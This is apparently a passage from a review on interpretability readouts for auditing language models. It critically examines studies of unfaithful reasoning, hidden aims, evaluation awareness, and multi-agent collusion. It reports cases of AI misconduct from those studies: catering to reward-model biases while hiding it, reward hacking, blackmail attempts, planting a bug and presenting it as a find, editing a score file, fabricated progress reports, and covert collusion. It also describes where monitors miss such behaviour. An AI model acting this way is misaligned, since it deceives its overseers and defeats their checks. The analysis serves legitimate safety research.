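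The researchers describe "BUT" as an internal objection that the model does not voice. Some other explanations look unlikely. "BUT" was much weaker when the reply started with the preferred option, so it doesn't follow every statement of preference equally. It was also much weaker in the base model given the same opening. "BUT" could still reflect a learned association. A model trained to favour animal welfare over cheap food has probably learned that statements in favour of cheap food tend to come with a qualification, so its internal state would favour "BUT" without the model evaluating the choice it has just been given.

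We know without a readout that the written argument does not explain the choice, because the researchers made the choice. The readout raises the further possibility that the model internally represents an objection to the chosen option. Removing the direction for "BUT" would test whether that objection affects the argument that follows. If the model then wrote a more one-sided case for the option, that would show the objection had an effect.

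#### Why a match is not proof either

When a concept appears in both the stated reasoning and the readouts, the match supports the stated reasoning less than it seems to, because it is partly a result of the model having written the word. Once the model has written "spider", later states reflect a text that contains the word, so finding it in their readouts is little evidence of how the model arrived at it. Readouts from before the word appears are more useful, but they may only show that the model is about to write it.

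Two models can also write similar replies while their readouts differ. Gurnee and colleagues gave a finished Claude model and its base version nine prompts in which a user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help. Both models replied with similar sympathy, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" were at the top of both readouts during the replies. In the finished model, these words also ranked at or near the top while it was reading the user's message. This was considerably less true of the base model. Comparing each reply only with the readout during that reply would show a match in both models and miss this difference.

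#### What an absence shows

If a concept appears in the written reasoning, its absence from the readout is weak evidence that the written step didn't contribute to the answer, unless the lens is good at showing that concept. The lens struggles with names of several tokens and with some numbers. The model may also not need to hold a result internally when it can reread it in the text.

A concept's absence from both the readout and the stated reasoning is the weakest evidence, though researchers do use it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) examines whether a model comes to believe a false statement that its prompt presents as a fact. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for not citing the tag that marks the fact, so its answers were no longer a good guide to what it believed. The study therefore counted words related to falsity in the Jacobian lens while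 the model wrote, and found no sign there that the model considered the fact false.

It is unclear whether the lens would have shown such a sign. In the preference experiment, "false" and similar words were common in Claude's readouts after a factual error, which gives the method some support, but that was a different model. The study also fitted its lens on the original model before training, and if training changes how a model represents doubt, the old lens may miss it. The result is equally consistent with a model that believes the statement and one that has learned to go along with it without preparing to comment on its truth.

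### How early the model settles on its answer

It is difficult to test whether a whole chain of stated reasoning matches the model's internal reasoning, so several studies test only when the model settles on its answer. If it has settled but keeps writing as if it were undecided, the text misrepresents its state. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call such text performative in *Reasoning Theater*.

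They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and tried to predict the final answer from the reasoning so far in three ways:

1. A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the model's internal states up to that point. The researchers trained it to predict the option the model would finally choose.
2. Forced answering cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose an option at once.
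3. A second language model reads the text and names the answer it has committed to, or reports that there isn't one yet.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the first words, while the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers summarise each comparison as the average difference between the rates at which two methods gain accuracy along the text, where a value near zero means that the two improve at about the same rate.

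| Model and questions | Probe against text monitor | Forced answer against text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe's confidence is above 90 percent from the start, but the model writes that it needs to recall the term and then goes through all four options three times.

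The probe result alone would be weak evidence. On easy questions the model usually ends up with the correct option, so a probe that can tell which option is correct will also predict the model's choice. Forced answering is better evidence because the model itself gives the answer when it has to stop. But it shows a disposition to answer in a certain way, which can change. In another example, a question about Python, the probe reached 90 percent confidence in an answer that is right for Python 2. The chain would have looked performative until the 38th step, when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3 and both the text and the probe switched answers.

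The early-exit results indicate how often such a correction matters. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident, they saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original performance. Most of the text was therefore unnecessary for the answer, although a small part of it apparently improved performance.

Some of the written hesitation tracks what happens inside the model. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were less than half as frequent in these responses, at 0.020 per step against 0.045 in the others. But the researchers could not establish whether the hesitation comes before or after a shift in the probe's prediction. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift. For GPT-OSS, they tended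 to come before a shift, and the pattern changed with the size of the window.

Simple probes that read one position at a time performed near chance at this task, while the successful probes combined states from many positions. A vocabulary readout also reads one position at a time, so it could miss an answer the model has already settled on. For example, a model can have settled on B even when B is hard to read from the state at a given comma.

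### An answer, or just the next word?

The opposite error is to conclude that a model has settled on an answer when its internal state is only preparing the next word. To test for this error, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, created puzzles with several named candidates and had two models reason through them in writing. They trained two probes of the same design on the internal states at the token just before the model first mentions a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear, and the other predicted the model's final answer. They kept only chains of reasoning that ended correctly, so the two targets always differed. In the main test, the right candidate had not yet appeared in the text.

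| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The same separation appeared before the last layer, starting at layer 20 of 32 in Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers also planted an artificial final-answer signal in the states, and the reader recovered it at a tenth of the full strength, so the reader could detect signals of that kind.

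They then measured how accurately the reader identified the final answer around the point where it first appears in the conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the answer appears, the reader's accuracy was 18.2 percent, which is chance. It rose to 39.3 percent four tokens before and 85.7 percent one token before, then fell to 38.9 percent two tokens after. Someone who sampled states just before the answer appears would find a strong answer signal and might take it for a decision.

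These puzzles need several steps, and models do poorly on them without written reasoning, so the models may not have decided on an answer at the earlier positions. The warning still applies, because it is about strong readings that occur without a decision.

The pattern did not hold for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode on 467 MMLU questions. Both the next candidate and the final answer were readable, but the final answer was more so. In this test, Han and colleagues used a reader that takes in the whole preceding text, so the model, the questions, the positions and the reader all changed together. A matched comparison failed because the reader for the next candidate did not train reliably, and Han and colleagues do not claim to know what reverses the order. The MMLU result is compatible with the early commitment that Boppana and colleagues report on such questions.

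Vocabulary readouts have the same problem as Han's readers, which are trained classifiers. The problem is worst for the logit lens and the tuned lens, which target the next token. The Jacobian lens also averages over later positions, but nearby positions account for much of that average. An auditor who finds "B" in a readout should therefore check whether the model is about to write "B" in a sentence that rejects it, such as "B can't be right because".

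### Step-by-step comparison with the logit lens

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made the largest comparison so far between a vocabulary readout and written reasoning. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems and split each chain of reasoning into steps. At the end of each step, they recorded whether the logit lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3, and whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text by then. They counted a step as aligned if both were true or neither was.

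For example, if the lens passes the threshold at step 2 of a ten-step chain and the text first contains the answer at step 8, steps 2 to 7 are misaligned, so alignment is 40 percent. Alignment averaged 61.9 percent across models and problem sets. It ranged from 4.4 percent for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, to 91.6 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro.

The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0 percent, is what they call a confabulated step, where the lens's reading hardly changes. They interpret these steps as text the model writes after it has committed to an answer. In one case the answer's probability is above 0.8 from the first step, and the model writes more than 30 further steps of valid reasoning.

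This measure of misalignment is coarse. It also counts cases where the text contains the answer but the lens doesn't show it, and on MMLU-Pro the answer usually appeared in the text first. Text that merely lists the options can count as having reached the answer. The lens is used to track the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a model that commits early to a wrong answer can look perfectly aligned because the correct one never appears in either the lens or the text.

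Han's problem also appears in the paper's own examples. On a question about a minimum value, Qwen2.5-14B derives the bound of 16 at its second step, but the lens gives the answer a probability of 0.00 there. At the next step the model writes "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability is 1.00. The researchers concede that the lens may be detecting the answer's token here rather than knowledge of the solution.

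On ProsQA, the models got almost none of the puzzles right without written reasoning and more than 94 percent right with it, yet the lens suggests that they commit to the correct answer very early in the text. A few words of reasoning may be enough, or the lens may be responding to pieces of words, since the puzzles use invented names such as "wumpus" and "impus" that share fragments. One of the paper's broader findings, that alignment was lower where written reasoning helped most, depends on ProsQA. The correlation is −0.42, but it becomes +0.09 when ProsQA is excluded.

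#### Does a second readout confirm the first?

To validate the logit lens, Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, which copies an internal state into a run on a different prompt and has the model put that state into words. On 8,864 steps from three models, the two methods agreed on whether the state contained the correct answer 75.6 percent of the time at mid-depth and 74.7 percent at the final layers. In every mid-depth disagreement, Patchscopes found the answer and the lens did not. The lens never found an answer that Patchscopes missed. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative.

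A lens that never detected anything at mid-depth would also produce exactly these figures. It would agree with Patchscopes on the 75.6 percent of steps where Patchscopes finds nothing, and it could never report an answer that Patchscopes misses. This could be what happened, because the lens's probability for the answer often rises only in the last layers. In most of the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, over 80 percent of the rise came in the last 13 percent of the layers. The more useful number is how often both methods found the answer, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show. The agreement of at least 99.2 percent with a tuned lens has the same limitation.

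Even perfect agreement between the two methods would not show that the model uses the answer. Both methods read the same internal state, so both would detect an answer that the model represents but does not use.

#### Interventions on the state and on the text

To test for use, the researchers weakened the direction $\hat d$ that the unembedding matrix assigns to the answer's token:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

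With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the component along $\hat d$. They also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever value changed the answer's probability most. Setting $\alpha = 10$ reverses the component and makes it nine times as large, so it is a push in the opposite direction rather than a removal.

The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ProsQA, where 55 percent of 20 answers switched between right and wrong. On GPQA Diamond, no setting changed more than 10 percent of answers. Some of the altered outputs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer. Since the model writes the answer token through $\hat d$, interfering with that direction can spoil the answer even if the model hadn't committed to it earlier. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs the direction to give its answer, but it doesn't establish the earlier commitment that the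 researchers want to show.

Their tests on the text are more informative. In one, they cut 2,088 chains at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. However, they chose the confabulated step at which the lens was most confident of the *correct* answer, so we should expect some advantage over a random step. The comparison with neighbouring steps is fairer. In that comparison, the effect was concentrated in problems with simple answers and disappeared on mathematics and GPQA Diamond.

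The other test left the chain whole and replaced the text of one step with equally long text from another problem. Replacing a confabulated step changed accuracy by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighbouring step lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and replacing a random other step lowered it by 2.1. This supports the claim that the answer doesn't depend on the confabulated steps. The small drops for the other steps also show that most single steps matter little.

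There is decent evidence that models write text their answers don't depend on, particularly for easy questions. Most of this evidence comes from the tampering tests and forced answering. The readout lets us guess which steps the answer doesn't depend on.

The kind of mismatch can also change with training. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, confabulated steps fell from 57.6 percent of mismatches in Qwen2.5 to 37.4 percent in the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while confident disagreements between the lens and the text rose from 7.1 to 28.9 percent. A monitor tuned on one model might therefore be tuned to the wrong kind of mismatch for the other.

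### Training a classifier on readouts

Instead of interpreting readouts word by word, one can train a classifier to tell faithful from unfaithful chains. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, do this with the Jacobian lens. They define a chain as faithful if it consistently reflects how the model computes the information relevant to its decision, which is correspondence in the terms used here. Their method, VERITAS, works as follows:

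1. It takes pairs of chains that answer the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and divides each into phases by relative length.
2. For each layer $\ell$ and phase $p$, it averages the difference between the internal states of the faithful chains, $\bar h^A$, and the unfaithful ones, $\bar h^B$, over the set $Q$ of questions:

$$\Delta_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big(\bar h^{A}_{q,\ell,p} - \bar h^{B}_{q,\ell,p}\big)$$

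3. It picks the words whose J-lens vectors point most nearly in the direction of $\Delta_{\ell,p}$.
4. For a new chain, it measures how strongly the states match these words at each layer and phase and how the match changes, and passes the results to a simple classifier.

Pairing chains by question prevents differences in subject matter from affecting the comparison. The selected words give some idea of what the classifier responds to. Words that point towards faithful chains mostly concern the context of the task and, later on, checking, while those that point towards unfaithful chains mostly concern explaining and reporting.

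The researchers report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged 0.749 on a Qwen3 model and 0.737 on a Llama 3.1 model. The best competing method scored 0.655 and 0.644 respectively. A language model that judged the text alone averaged about 0.575 on the Qwen3 chains, so using the internal states seems to help.

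It is less clear that the vocabulary itself helps. On BonaFide, one of the datasets, an ordinary probe of the middle token's state ranked the Qwen3 chains slightly better than VERITAS (0.898 against 0.883), although VERITAS had the higher balanced accuracy. The states also come from the ends of sentences and clauses, where they reflect what the model has just written. If unfaithful chains contain more words of explanation, the classifier may be detecting their style. A baseline that counts words in the visible text would be an easy way to test this, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

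The classifier is also limited by its labels, because it learns to reproduce a benchmark's judgments about which chains are faithful. A high score doesn't show that the selected words took part in the reasoning. A different experiment could test this by changing the states along those words' directions and checking whether the chain then departs from the computation.

The error rate is a more immediate concern for an auditor. Suppose one chain in ten is unfaithful and the classifier is right 75 percent of the time on both kinds. Out of 1,000 chains, it would flag 75 of the 100 unfaithful ones and 225 of the 900 faithful ones, so three out of four flags would be false alarms. That may be acceptable for choosing which transcripts to examine, but a flag on a single transcript is poor grounds for calling its reasoning unfaithful.

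## Inferring hidden aims and suspicion of being tested from readouts

Developers audit models for undisclosed aims and for signs that they behave well only because they have recognised a test. A model's written output is poor evidence of either. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, the model recognised evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the older Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Donnelly and colleagues, who cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that when such remarks become rarer, the model may be recognising fewer tests, or it may have stopped writing down that it recognises them.

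Auditors have begun using readouts to try to tell these two apart. The readouts often contain alarming words, such as "fraud", "leverage" or "murder". Such a word can be evidence only of a tendency to say it, of a concept the model uses in choosing what to do, or of an intention. Intention is the strongest of these claims. A model that intends to deceive someone would try different means as circumstances changed, and would stop trying if someone changed the part of its internal state that represents the outcome it is pursuing.

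### "Reward" and "bias" in reply to a multiplication

The clearest case of a disposition without reasoning comes from a model that Marks and colleagues trained in 2025 to have a hidden aim. They trained it to believe that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have a fixed set of biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases and to hide this from users.

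In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to this model at the start of its replies and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words in the middle layers. The prompts were requests that touch on one of the biases (such as a recipe for banana bread), questions about the model itself, and unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The two words appeared consistently for all three kinds, most often for the requests that touch on a bias. They never appeared in a baseline model without the hidden aim. The logit lens did not show them in the trained model either.

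Neither word helps calculate 391, and a multiplication problem gives the model no bias to cater to. For that prompt, the readout shows a tendency left over from training, not how the model got its answer. The baseline rules out the possibility that all such assistants begin their replies in a state that favours "reward", which makes the readout good evidence of a tendency. The banana bread prompt is less clear, because the model does tend to add chocolate there and the state behind "reward" may be part of the reason. Testing this would require removing the two directions and checking whether the model still adds chocolate, but the researchers only read the states.

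We know the model's aim from how Marks and colleagues trained it, and Gurnee and colleagues already knew it when they chose which two words to look for. Most of the other words at that position were similar to "ai", "assistant" and "bot". An auditor who found "bias" among them might just as well suspect that the developer had trained the model to avoid prejudice. The researchers call the finding a "standing representation" of the hidden objective and suggest using the lens for screening, which seems sensible. Because such a word appears whatever the task, it is a good sign that something in training put it there, but it does little to explain any particular reply.

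### Deception words in a model that had not yet learned to cheat

Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to hack its rewards, that is, to get a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They had four versions of it from successive stages of training. They used 40 ordinary coding requests as prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test and asked for code that passes it. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared among the top ten words in the readout. These words appeared most often when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the state at that word.

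| Version of the model | Deception words at "I" |
|---|---|
| Baseline | almost none |
| After training on invented documents that describe ways to hack coding tasks | already strong |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to hack | strongest |
| After safety training | weaker, but still present |

One prompt is a request for a function that checks credit-card numbers. The baseline's readout contains "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other three versions' readouts are full of words like "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately". The researchers describe this as "a representation of deceptive intent at the moment it commits to responding".

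That description is hard to reconcile with the second row of the table. The model had read about hacking but had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning that later taught it to hack. The credit-card request also contained no test to cheat on.

The words could still mark an aim, but they could also mark knowledge of a topic. Training on the documents may have been enough to make the model inclined to cheat, and the signal then grew and shrank with the misconduct, as one would expect if the words marked an aim. However, a model that has read many documents about faked code will associate coding with faking, whoever is doing the coding. This would explain why the lens showed nothing on prompts unrelated to code. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the association because the model practised hacking.

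A third possibility is that the model has formed a self-image and come to describe itself as the sort of assistant that cheats. The strong signal at "I" fits this possibility best, and the researchers suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity. A self-image might well affect behaviour, but it isn't a plan for the current task. Part of the signal may also appear simply because "secretly" and "deliberately" are adverbs that easily follow "I".

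If the words mark a topic, they should be about as strong when the reply begins with "She" or "The contractor" as when it begins with "I". If they mark an aim, removing the words' directions should reduce hacking on the prompts with tests. The published comparison consists only of readings, so it shows only that training on documents was enough to create a tendency.

### Removing "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail scenario

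The experiment on the blackmail scenario with the executive's affair includes an intervention as well as readouts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's readouts, Gurnee and colleagues found "fake" and "fictional" early on, "leverage" and "scandal" during the emails about the affair, "survival" and "threat" during the shutdown announcement, and "threatening", "assassination" and "murder" just before the model's turn.

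The researchers tested whether the model's recognition of a staged situation affects its behaviour. They chose 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation", "benchmark" and "testing", from words that had reached the top 20 somewhere in the readouts of six blackmail prompts. They then removed these tokens' directions from the middle layers at every position and ran each prompt 30 times.

| | Directions intact | Directions removed |
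|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

All 13 attempts occurred in runs with the directions removed. If the removal had no effect and the runs were independent, this would happen only about once in 10,000 times, so the removal almost certainly changed the model's behaviour.

The drop from 71 to 3 percent is less informative than it looks, because removing the direction for "fictional" makes a model less likely to write "fictional" regardless of any other effects. The drop probably reflects more than this, since the model typically wrote that the situation was "clearly a test of my ethics", and "test" was not on the list, although "testing" was. The rise in blackmail is better evidence that the model uses these representations, because nothing about how the directions were computed links them to blackmail.

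However, the comparison lacks a control in which the researchers removed 28 unrelated directions that were just as active. They had selected the tokens from readouts of the same prompts, so removing their directions was bound to take out something substantial there. The list also includes "hypoth", "evalu" and "experiment", and a model that loses these directions may get worse at considering consequences or checking its own plans. Either could lead to more blackmail without changing whether the model takes the situation to be real. The same researchers did use such a control in their experiment on avoiding a country's name, where suppressing a different concept of the same category equally strongly had a much smaller effect than suppressing the right one.

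They do have some support from a different method, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a state down into many learned features. One feature responds to hoax science articles and to the blackmail prompt, and its Jacobian lens readout contains "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". With this feature suppressed, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. This result doesn't depend on the word list, but it concerns what the model states, not whether it attempts blackmail.

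The evidence therefore suggests that the model uses what the readouts show, with some doubt about how specific the effect is, but it does not show what the model intends. "Leverage", "threatening" and "murder" sound most like a plan, yet with all its directions intact the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so an auditor who took those words for a plan would have raised a false alarm every time. The researchers make the weaker claim that the model considers coercion, and anyone who reads about an affair and a threatened shutdown in the same inbox will think of blackmail. To test whether "leverage" and "threatening" contribute to the act, researchers could remove their directions as well and see whether the 13 attempts disappear.

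The blackmail rate of 13 in 180 is also not an estimate of how often Claude would commit blackmail in a real company, because removing the directions for "fake", "testing" and 26 other tokens does not put a model in the same state as believing the situation is real. In the large majority of altered runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

### Cases with readings only

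The same study describes four cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In these cases, the researchers read the model's internal states but did not change them.

| What the model did | Words in the readout | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to find a kernel bug, planted one and presented it as a discovery | "panic" at the comma where it changes course, then "fake" on the verb "add" | "kernel panic" is the usual name for a fatal kernel error |
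| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation" while it typed the false values, "realistic" as it decided to make the edit | the words describe the edit |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value without saying so | "hiding" before the tool had answered, "secret" afterwards | the system prompt presents tool calls as private |
| Had a subagent approve its own action and used this as if a person had approved it | "fake" and "fraud", then "unsafe" | the words describe the message |

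Gurnee and colleagues list "panic" among the model's emotional reactions. Programmers also use "panic" for the worst kind of crash in a kernel, the core of an operating system, so the word could appear simply because the model has spent a long time searching for a kernel bug. The word appears at the turning point, which somewhat favours the emotional reading. It would be easy to check whether "panic" also appears earlier in the search, before anything has gone wrong. The researchers themselves trace "hiding" to the system prompt.

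In all four cases, the transcript already shows the misconduct. The readouts might also show whether the model represented its act as dishonest or made an honest mistake, which matters a great deal to an auditor. The readout "fake" at the verb "add" suggests the former, because the model had not yet written any word related to deception. But a model can represent an act as fake without aiming to deceive anybody with it. These cases are evidence of a tendency to describe the act in such words, and they are a good reason to try an intervention, which nobody has reported doing.

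In an earlier audit, the auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress instead. The readout inside the search results contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The researchers conclude that the model recognised a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model that reads it, and that it left the results out for this reason. The readout supports the first claim fairly well, since "injection" is a specific word with few other reasons to appear there. It doesn't show that the recognition caused the omission, which would require an intervention on the model's internal states.

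An automated auditor with access to the lens ran into a similar limit. In one transcript, the model sees a scoring rule that rewards even numbers, and a user asks it for a random odd number. It answers 42. The auditor had to judge whether the model registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The auditor found "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" in the readout and called the evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive". It scored an average of 4.5 out of 10 for the claims about this transcript, compared with 10.0 when it used a natural-language autoencoder, a more resource-intensive tool that describes a state in sentences. But the reference answers came from the autoencoder. The auditor's caution with the lens lowered its score but was arguably right, since "reward" was also in the prompt.

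### Measuring evaluation awareness across many transcripts

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to turn the lens into a measure of evaluation awareness. If $p_\ell(w)$ is the probability that the lens gives to word $w$ at layer $\ell$, their score is

$$s = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell}\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{w \in E}\log p_\ell(w) - \operatorname*{mean}_{w \in C}\log p_\ell(w)\Big]$$

Here $E$ contains only "fictional" and "simulation", $C$ contains a hundred unrelated words such as "guitar", and the layers are the middle ones. The score is high when the two words in $E$ appear more strongly in the readout than the words in $C$.

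They tested the score on Opus 4.6 by pushing the model's states towards "test" or towards "ordinary conversation", and it moved in the matching direction on all six sets of evaluations. When they rewrote evaluation prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell on all eleven sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. Real use at Anthropic had average scores near 1, and the most recognisable evaluations scored two to three points higher. However, six of the sixteen evaluations scored no higher than ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

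They also compared the score with verdicts based on the natural-language autoencoder and found an AUC of 0.853. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both methods read the same states, so this result shows that they largely agree about what is readable, but not that either is right about what the model recognised.

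Another experiment in the same study gives a reason to doubt the score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a character such as a demon or a poet, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high just before its reply, but not when it answered as Claude. One of the score's two words can therefore appear because of role-play rather than suspicion of a test. The researchers mention a similar problem with conversations about novels and suggest that a language model could filter out such cases.

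Checking a measure of this kind requires a label for each prompt that shows whether the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that produces such a label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign "§" to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed remarks about tests and about the sign from the model's reasoning. The sign worked roughly as intended. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the model used the sign in fewer than 1 percent of its answers on every set of prompts where they added this statement.

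The researchers then tried to use the model's states to predict the sign before it appeared. They tested 22 ways of scoring Jacobian lens readouts, ten linear probes, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's states. The lens did best just before the model began to reason. The table gives the AUC at that point for two scores. One is the best of the 22, which subtracts deployment words from a long list of evaluation words. The other is a score that the researchers name after Anthropic.

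| Prompts | Best lens score | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 |

The best probe had a median of 0.661 and the question-answering model 0.632. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is reliable. Even the 0.717 is probably optimistic, because it comes from the best of 22 scores. The BBH result is also hard to interpret, because these prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

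These results don't refute the blackmail experiment, partly because the organism tests whether readouts detect that a model recognizes an exam question. The suspicion that an inbox is staged may look different inside a model. The organism used the sign on 99.7 percent of exam questions from MMLU but only 0.2 percent of a set of scenarios in which an agent could turn against its employer. Its use of the sign matched the original model's remarks about test questions, but not that model's remarks about why someone was making a request.

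The result is also worrying because a Jacobian lens readout measures a disposition to speak, and the researchers had trained the model not to speak about tests. If that training also weakens the internal tendency to say "evaluation", readouts will get worse at detecting that the model has recognised a test just when its written reasoning stops mentioning it. The researchers fitted the lens on the original model, which would help if the training changed only the later layers. The low scores could equally come from changes in earlier layers, the choice of words or noise in the label. Whatever the cause, a low readout score is weak evidence that a model trained in this way hasn't recognised a test.

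### What colluding agents share

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters, as four agents working on a shared task. In half of the runs, two of the agents had private instructions to work together against the task. Readouts taken just before the agents replied contained at least one word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluding agents, and for 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions.

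The difference between 86 and 33 is less impressive for two reasons. The researchers chose the words from those over-represented in the colluders' readouts at this same position, which favours the colluders. The colluders had also just read instructions to deceive, and concepts mentioned in a prompt often appear in the readout, so an agent that read the same instructions but intended to report them might show the same words.

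Words of remorse were the most distinctive, appearing in the readouts of 51 colluders and 3 honest agents. The instructions are less likely to contain such words, so they could reflect the model's own reaction. But most of the words on the list are forms of "apologise" and "regret", and the researchers read the states where a reply begins. A model given an improper instruction is inclined to refuse, and refusals often open with an apology. The apparent remorse about deceiving may therefore be a tendency to write "I apologise, but I can't help with that", which the model did not act on.

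Molinari and Bettineschi also looked for concepts that two agents share and the others don't. Let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if agents $i$ and $j$ both have a concept in their readouts, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ agents, the pair's score for that concept is

$$r_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; g_{ij} - \frac{1}{2(N-2)}\sum_{k \ne i,j}(g_{ik} + g_{jk})\Big)$$

With four agents, a concept that only the pair has scores 1, one that a third agent also has scores 0.5, and one that all four have scores 0. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the colluding pair had a word from the lists that neither of the other agents had. Some pair met this condition in only 4 of the 50 honest runs.

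A version of this score that uses no word list detected collusion with an average AUC of 0.921 across four models. A fixed list of 18 words such as "fake", "secretly" and "scheme" averaged 0.745, and on one model it scored 0.395, no better than chance. Looking at which words the agents share was therefore more useful than looking for words that sound sinister. The version without a list assumes that honest agents have similar roles. On scenarios with different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, its AUC fell to 0.519, because honest agents with related jobs also share concepts.

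In a card game used in the study, one player secretly signals the state of the card count through small talk, and the receiver writes a private note that the count is negative, neutral or hot. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "Negative" and "HOT" directions in the receiver's state everywhere except at the last position before the answer.

| True count | Read as negative, before and after | Read as hot, before and after |
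|---|---|---|
| Negative (61 hands) | 92% → 57% | 2% → 30% |
| Hot (42 hands) | 7% → 0% | 81% → 90% |

With a stronger exchange, the receiver read 57 percent of negative hands as hot. When random pairs of words were exchanged at the same strength, it read at most 2 percent of them as hot. The researchers conclude that the receiver decodes the signal through these concepts.

The hot hands don't fit that conclusion well. If the model relied on the two directions to represent the count, exchanging them should also have made the receiver read hot hands as negative. Instead, it read them as hot more often than before. Perhaps the "Negative" direction is stronger than the "HOT" direction in almost every hand, so exchanging them almost always strengthens "HOT". The intervention would then just push the model towards saying "hot", much as the injected "lightning" vector made a model say "lightning".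 Random pairs can't rule this out, because they don't push towards "hot". The experiment shows that the directions affect what the receiver writes, which is strong evidence of a disposition but only partial evidence that the model uses them to decode the signal. A change in how much the receiver bets would be more convincing, because the receiver doesn't bet by saying "hot".

### How system cards word such evidence

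System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are worded more cautiously than the research papers. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on "inhibiting" and "probing" the model's "internal representations of evaluation awareness". That phrase refers to something in the model's internal state that researchers can suppress or measure, and leaves open what the model thinks.

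Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts its analyses of the model's internals in a chapter called "Reliability of this assessment", next to a section on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. This placement treats internal evidence mainly as a check on whether the behavioural results can be trusted. The executive summary bases its verdict that Opus 5 is Anthropic's most aligned model so far on scores from an automated audit of behaviour, and cites no readouts in support.

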